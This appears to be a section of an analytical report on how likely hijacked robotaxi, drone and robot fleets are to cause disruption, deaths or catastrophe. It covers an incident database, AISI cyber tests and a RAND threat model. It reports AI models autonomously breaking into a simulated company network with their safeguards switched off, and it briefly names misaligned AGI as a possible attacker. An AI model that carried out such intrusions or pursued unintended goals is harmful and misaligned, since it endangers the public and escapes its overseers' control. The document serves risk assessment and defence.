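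When a system was stopped, an institution usually stopped it. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered stops in 58, courts ordered them in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut systems off in 34. A technical control inside the system stopped it in only 32 cases.

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, did the first round of coding independently. In about 80 per cent of cases, they agreed on what, if anything, had stopped the system. That figure overstates how reliable the coding was, because most cases had no stop. Perez's statistics imply that two coders choosing at random, in the same proportions, would have agreed about 63 per cent of the time. Perez resolved disagreements using rules fixed in advance and personally decided the disputed cases involving physical harm or autonomous systems. In a check of 24 difficult cases on which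 the models had agreed, Perez changed five.

The database is also a collection of things that went wrong. If somebody stops a robot before it hurts anyone, there may be nothing to report, so 80 per cent is probably too high an estimate for all dangerous AI failures.

In 632 of the cases without a stop, Perez judged that a stop had been possible but something it required was missing. The table shows what was missing for each type of harm.

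| Type of harm | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

Physical harm often happens too quickly for an official to intervene. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry that its cameras hadn't distinguished from the bright sky. Even a regulator with unlimited authority couldn't have acted in time, but a system that detected the lorry and braked might have prevented the crash. By contrast, American courts for years used a program called COMPAS to predict whether defendants would reoffend, despite documented problems with its accuracy and racial bias. Switching it off would have been technically easy, but no institution had the job of reviewing and withdrawing it.

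The overall split of 506 legal gaps to 126 technical ones depends heavily on one coding decision. Perez counted deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, although reliably screening them in advance isn't technically possible either. Chatbots complicate the physical category, because 18 of its 51 technical gaps involved them, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice.

Among the autonomous systems, which are more relevant to fleets, 30 cases lacked the technical means to stop the system and five lacked the legal authority. The 30 included 15 vehicles, eight robots and six software agents. The numbers are small, but they suggest that giving officials more power to stop robots would achieve little unless manufacturers also had to build machines that can stop safely.

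Trading agents may not fit the economic pattern in the table. Most economic harms in the database seem to have lasted long enough for someone with authority to step in, but a hijacked trading agent can lose large sums within minutes. The law probably needs to require automatic limits on these agents as well as decide who may order a stop.

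## How likely large-scale harm is

No one seems to have published an estimate of how likely a hijacked fleet is to cause a disaster. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, an online guide to the field, lists as an open question how much damage cyberattacks on widely used robots could do. According to the guide, almost no work connects robotics with catastrophic risk, and one of the few exceptions is a paper from the American research organisation RAND, *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*. In it, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that an adversary who used AI to take over robots on a large scale could mount a catastrophic attack on the United States.

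The likelihood of large-scale harm depends on what counts as large-scale. In this section, "disruption" means an attack that interrupts services, costs money or delays emergency crews. "Many deaths" means a single attack that kills dozens or hundreds of people. A "catastrophe" would kill thousands, or cut off something a country needs for long enough to endanger its population. The boundaries are rough, but the levels are worth separating because evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

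The case for a catastrophe rests on five premises:

1. Fleets are becoming large enough to cause one.
2. Attackers can gain access to a whole fleet.
3. They can keep that access until the harm is done.
4. Hijacked machines can do more than stop.
5. Attackers would prefer this method to cheaper ones.

Vermeer and colleagues' case needs something like all five premises, though they don't set it out this way. Since every premise has to hold, a catastrophe of this kind can't be more likely than the least likely premise. But multiplying five separate guesses could give too low a probability, because the premises are linked. An intruder who controlled a company's update system would have fleet-wide access, and might also be able to block repairs and change how the machines move. Disruption needs less than a catastrophe does, since machines can cause plenty of it just by stopping.

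### Fleet size

Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, according to Fortune. That is about 16 rides a day for each of the 4,488 cars it recalled that month. If a typical ride lasts 20 minutes, roughly 1,000 of the cars are carrying passengers at an average moment, and more at rush hour. An attacker who could make these cars crash could kill many people. Disruption would take far fewer cars, since about 100 stopped cars caused hours of trouble in Wuhan.

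Vermeer and colleagues use a much bigger number, the sum of projections for driverless vehicles, drones and mobile robots worldwide. They find that these machines will far outnumber the US government's civilian and military staff, and conclude that the officials who protect Americans from them will be vastly outnumbered.

That total is a poor guide to how much one attacker could control, because it combines machines from many companies and countries, and most of them share no server or key. Many also can't do much harm, including the million robots that Amazon keeps mostly behind warehouse fences. The number of machines that share a single point of failure would be more informative, but nobody seems to have published it.

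The total would matter more if a few suppliers came to dominate. Vermeer and colleagues note that many leading makers of humanoid robots are Chinese, and worry that American customers could come to depend on them. A few suppliers already dominate the market for ordinary connected cars, which is why the Manhattan traffic model's results were more worrying for those cars than for robotaxis.

Robotaxis will take longer to reach such numbers. Kara Kockelman, a transport engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told Taiwan's Central News Agency in September 2026 that it might be 20 years before driverless cars make more than half of car trips in many American cities. She expects factory capacity, regulation and the slow replacement of existing cars to limit their spread. At the time, Texas had registered 988 driverless Waymos and 420 Teslas. The first premise therefore holds for disruption,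 and probably for many deaths, but no robotaxi fleet is yet large enough to cause a catastrophe on its own.

### Access to a whole fleet

Fleet-wide access has already happened in the DJI Romo case, and the attack on Viasat's modems showed that a hostile attacker can gain it too. But vacuum cleaners and home modems are probably easier to break into than robotaxis, because companies that carry passengers have more to lose and may employ much better security staff.

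Recent AI models make that less reassuring. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026 a model completed the test on AISI's small, weakly defended network for the first time. AISI then built harder networks, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every run they completed. The times and costs below come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

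| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The network had taken five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

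The task was easier than a real attack because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) concludes that the result doesn't show someone using the public version could break into a real company. The test also covered only a company network, and someone attacking a fleet would still have to get an order or an update past the checks on the machines themselves.

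Results against individual products are less one-sided. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, describes challenges using real software and hardware, of which the model solved 63 per cent of the easy ones, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, but none at the top level, "Elite". This was the earlier of the two Astra models, so the newer one may do better.

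Safeguards restrain attackers only while the attackers depend on a model that the developer runs, because an attacker who downloads a model can try to remove its safeguards. In mid-2026 AISI found that leading downloadable models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, attackers could have a downloadable model like GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-2027. But AISI cautioned that its estimate doesn't predict whether downloadable models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

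Defenders can use the same AI models as attackers to find flaws in their own systems first. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, said in November that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. As an example, he said the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). A fleet operator also has an advantage over an attacker because it can give an AI model its source code and let the model test every server.

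In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Horne's colleague Dave Chismon still thinks AI favours attackers for now, because defenders can't yet use it as freely. This seems especially likely for robots. A company can repair its own server within a day, but an AI system that rewrote a robot's driving software that quickly might cause an accident. Somebody has to test each change first, and attackers can strike in the meantime.

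So far, AI seems mostly to be making familiar attacks easier to carry out. Until early November, British officials had seen many more patches but no matching rise in attacks. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. None of these attacks exploited a new kind of weakness. This is little reassurance for fleets, because the faults in consumer robots, such as shared keys and missing ownership checks, were also of familiar kinds.

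The second premise is therefore well supported for badly secured fleets. It remains unproven for robotaxis, though each advance in AI makes it harder to dismiss. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) makes a stronger claim about other essential systems, warning that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

### Time to do the harm

An intruder needs time to learn how a fleet works and then to use it. In August 2026 the American cybersecurity agency CISA published the results of test attacks its staff had carried out on a government services body and a water company, using the same approach against both. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that one security team never responded because thousands of false alarms had hidden the real ones. The testers read that team's email to check whether anyone had noticed them.

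The other team caught the first intrusion and disconnected the affected machines within 2 to 20 minutes. This slowed the testers, but they eventually took over both organisations' Windows networks and reached the systems each had named as most sensitive. Two organisations are a very small sample, and neither ran a robot fleet.

Attackers can prepare a fleet attack quietly, but once hundreds of cars stop or leave their routes, passengers, police and the company know that something is wrong. The operator can shut down its backend, and a mobile network can cut the connection, as one did for more than a million Fiat Chrysler vehicles in 2015. Batteries also run down, and delivery drones can't fly far.

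Some attacks do their harm before a response can help. The attack on Viasat's modems and the Binance theft were both over within hours, and an attacker could stop a fleet of cars even faster. But a long campaign of violence would require the attacker to keep control while the operator, the police and perhaps the army tried to end it.

Vermeer and colleagues single out robots with enough onboard computing power to run a highly capable AI model. Such a robot could pursue a malicious instruction on its own, so cutting its connection might not stop it. They suggest giving a robot only the computing power its job requires, and letting it install new software only when it is parked and plugged in at an authorised station. The second measure would make a sudden takeover harder but would also delay urgent software fixes.

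With today's machines, the third premise is strong for theft and short stoppages. It weakens as the intended harm grows, because larger attacks usually take longer and attract more attention.

### More than stopping

The Jeep demonstration and the crashes of Amazon's drones show that such machines can do serious damage. No attacker is publicly known to have caused such damage with a whole fleet.

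Kockelman calls hacking the greatest risk of driverless cars, but the harm she describes is modest and fits the public record well. She says malicious software could force the vehicles to stop running until the company fixed the problem.

Her view doesn't rule out a worse attack, such as a malicious update that removed every car's collision avoidance. This would be much harder than stopping the fleet, but nothing in the published evidence suggests it is impossible.

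The worst cases in the RAND paper depend on robots that move easily, have skilful hands and are controlled by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Such a robot could use tools, open doors and adapt when its plan failed, while a robotaxi can only drive and a robot vacuum can do very little. Vermeer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that experts didn't agree on when AGI would arrive. AI has advanced quickly since then, but such a catastrophe would also require very large numbers of capable robots, and humanoids are only starting to move from trials into factories.

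The paper's conclusions are more moderate than its title. It says the benefits of robots will probably outweigh the risks in most settings, and that existing security practices could reduce the risks if companies applied them properly. It mainly proposes favouring specialised robots over general ones, leaving out abilities that a job doesn't need, and banning the most dangerous combinations.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) also describes four runs of a RAND exercise on a robot attack, the "Robot Insurgency" scenario, in which participants played senior American security officials and recommended a response. The exercise may well have revealed gaps in the government's plans, but it can't show how likely such an attack is, because the organisers chose the scenario.

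This premise has the least evidence of the first four. Researchers have shown fleet-wide access in some products and dangerous control of single vehicles in others, but nobody has publicly shown both together in a working fleet.

### Who would choose this method

An attacker who could hijack a fleet might still have easier ways to get the same result. How hijacking compares with those alternatives differs for criminals, states and terrorists.

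| Attacker | Main motive | Means | Cheaper options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | Money | Often limited, but they can buy stolen logins and hacking tools | Fraud, theft from accounts, ransomware on office computers |
| States | Sabotage, spying, pressure on other governments | Skilled staff, years of preparation, sometimes power over a manufacturer | Attacks on ordinary business systems, or military force in a war |
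| Terrorists | Fear and death | Usually far less technical skill than a state | Guns, bombs, ordinary vehicles, purchased drones |

Criminals have a strong financial motive to hijack trading agents, and they could also stop a fleet and demand a ransom. Mass killing would earn them nothing and would bring a huge police response. People could still die by accident, for example if a stopped fleet delayed an ambulance. This category also overlaps with the next one, since the FBI blamed the Binance theft on hackers it links to North Korea.

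States are the most capable attackers. American officials blamed Russia for the Viasat attack and France blamed Iran for the attack on its supermarket fridges, so states seem willing to use commercial equipment to cause disruption abroad. Killing hundreds of people would be a much bigger step, because the victims' government might treat it as an act of war. A state with secret access to a fleet might prefer to save it for a crisis. That restraint could disappear during a war, but the state could then also use missiles and military drones.

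Terrorists may have the strongest wish to kill strangers, but they usually have the weakest technical means. They can obtain a purchased drone or a lorry much more easily than a robotaxi company's signing key. Hijacking does offer distance, and Vermeer and colleagues emphasise that individuals could commit crimes through robots with less risk of injury or identification. That protection matters less to an attacker who expects to die or wants to claim responsibility.

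Vermeer and colleagues rank attackers by how much damage they could do. In their table, states could wage general warfare through robots and organised groups could cause several mass-casualty events, but the cell for a catastrophe caused by one individual is blank. They assume that all these attackers have AGI to help, and they don't estimate how many would want to cause such harm.

AI could change the comparison by making access cheaper. If a few hundred dollars of computing could replace weeks of work by skilled hackers, more groups could try, and some might break into fleets that only states can reach today. But the AISI figures cover only computing, not reconnaissance, mistakes or avoiding arrest. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change hostile groups' basic goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. If that is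 right, the first effect on fleets should be more theft, spying and extortion.

An AI system acting on its own might not fit any of these categories. Vermeer and colleagues list among the possible attackers "misaligned AGI", meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The attack on Hugging Face showed that an attack doesn't always need a person with a motive, but it isn't evidence that AI agents would try to control robots.

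The fifth premise is the weakest for mass killing in peacetime, because attackers with the means have reasons to hold back and those with the motive have simpler methods. The premise is much stronger for remote disruption, which may suit a hostile state well.

### Disruption, many deaths and catastrophe

Malfunctions have already shown how much disruption a stopped fleet can cause, and attackers have caused similar or greater disruption through modems, fridges and fake taxi orders. Further incidents seem likely as fleets grow. Deliberately stopping a robotaxi fleet would be new, but it would require no ability clearly beyond today's attackers.

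Security companies often make stronger predictions. Tomer Weingarten, who runs SentinelOne, warned that the AI models behind driverless cars and humanoid robots would become prime targets for hackers within a year. Axios' *Hackers are coming for AI in the physical world* points out that SentinelOne sells protection for AI systems, so it benefits if customers prepare for such attacks. Weingarten's example was a roadside sign that misleads a car's AI model. Like the signs tested at Santa Cruz, such a sign would affect only the vehicles that passed it.

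Recorded Future calls a major incident involving AI-controlled robots "almost certain" within a decade. It defines such an incident broadly enough to include a long factory shutdown, a single injury caused by a hijacked robot, or a robot that maps a secret site, so the forecast could come true without anyone dying. The company also recommends its own monitoring service in the same article. That commercial interest doesn't make the warning wrong, and "almost certain" may be reasonable for an event defined so broadly. But the forecast is very little help in estimating the likelihood of mass casualties.

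An attack that killed many people is plausible, though the evidence for it is indirect. Hijacked machines could kill people by crashing, or by stopping so that deliveries are missed and ambulances are blocked. The second may be more likely, because attackers would only need to stop a fleet at a bad moment. A delay like the ambulance's in San Francisco can kill a patient, but dozens of deaths would require many such delays or a long failure of medical supplies.

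The risk also has to be weighed against the crashes that driverless cars prevent. Kockelman thinks that with enough support they could be five or even ten times as safe as human drivers, who get tired and distracted. The measured improvement is smaller. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million driverless miles, in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

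That is a difference of 2.78 crashes per million miles, or 278 per 100 million miles. A hijacking would have to cause about 278 crashes of similar severity to cancel the benefit of 100 million miles of driving. This is a strong argument against banning robotaxis over the risk of hacking. It is a weaker argument against spending on security, because a company can keep the benefit while reducing the risk. The safety record also can't show how large the hacking risk is, since it covers a period with no known attack of this kind.

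The evidence that hijacked fleets could cause a catastrophe is mostly argument about what future robots could do. None of the incidents described here comes close to thousands of deaths, and even the Binance theft caused only financial losses. A catastrophe would probably require a hostile state, a widely shared weakness, machines far more capable than today's, and a failure to stop the attack for hours or days. This combination could become more likely if general-purpose robots spread with the same security faults as current ones.

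Vermeer and colleagues argue that governments shouldn't wait for that, because designs and standards are cheaper to change before millions of robots depend on them. Their argument doesn't depend on a catastrophe being likely, because many of the same measures, such as protecting updates and leaving out unnecessary abilities, would also reduce the smaller harms that are already happening.
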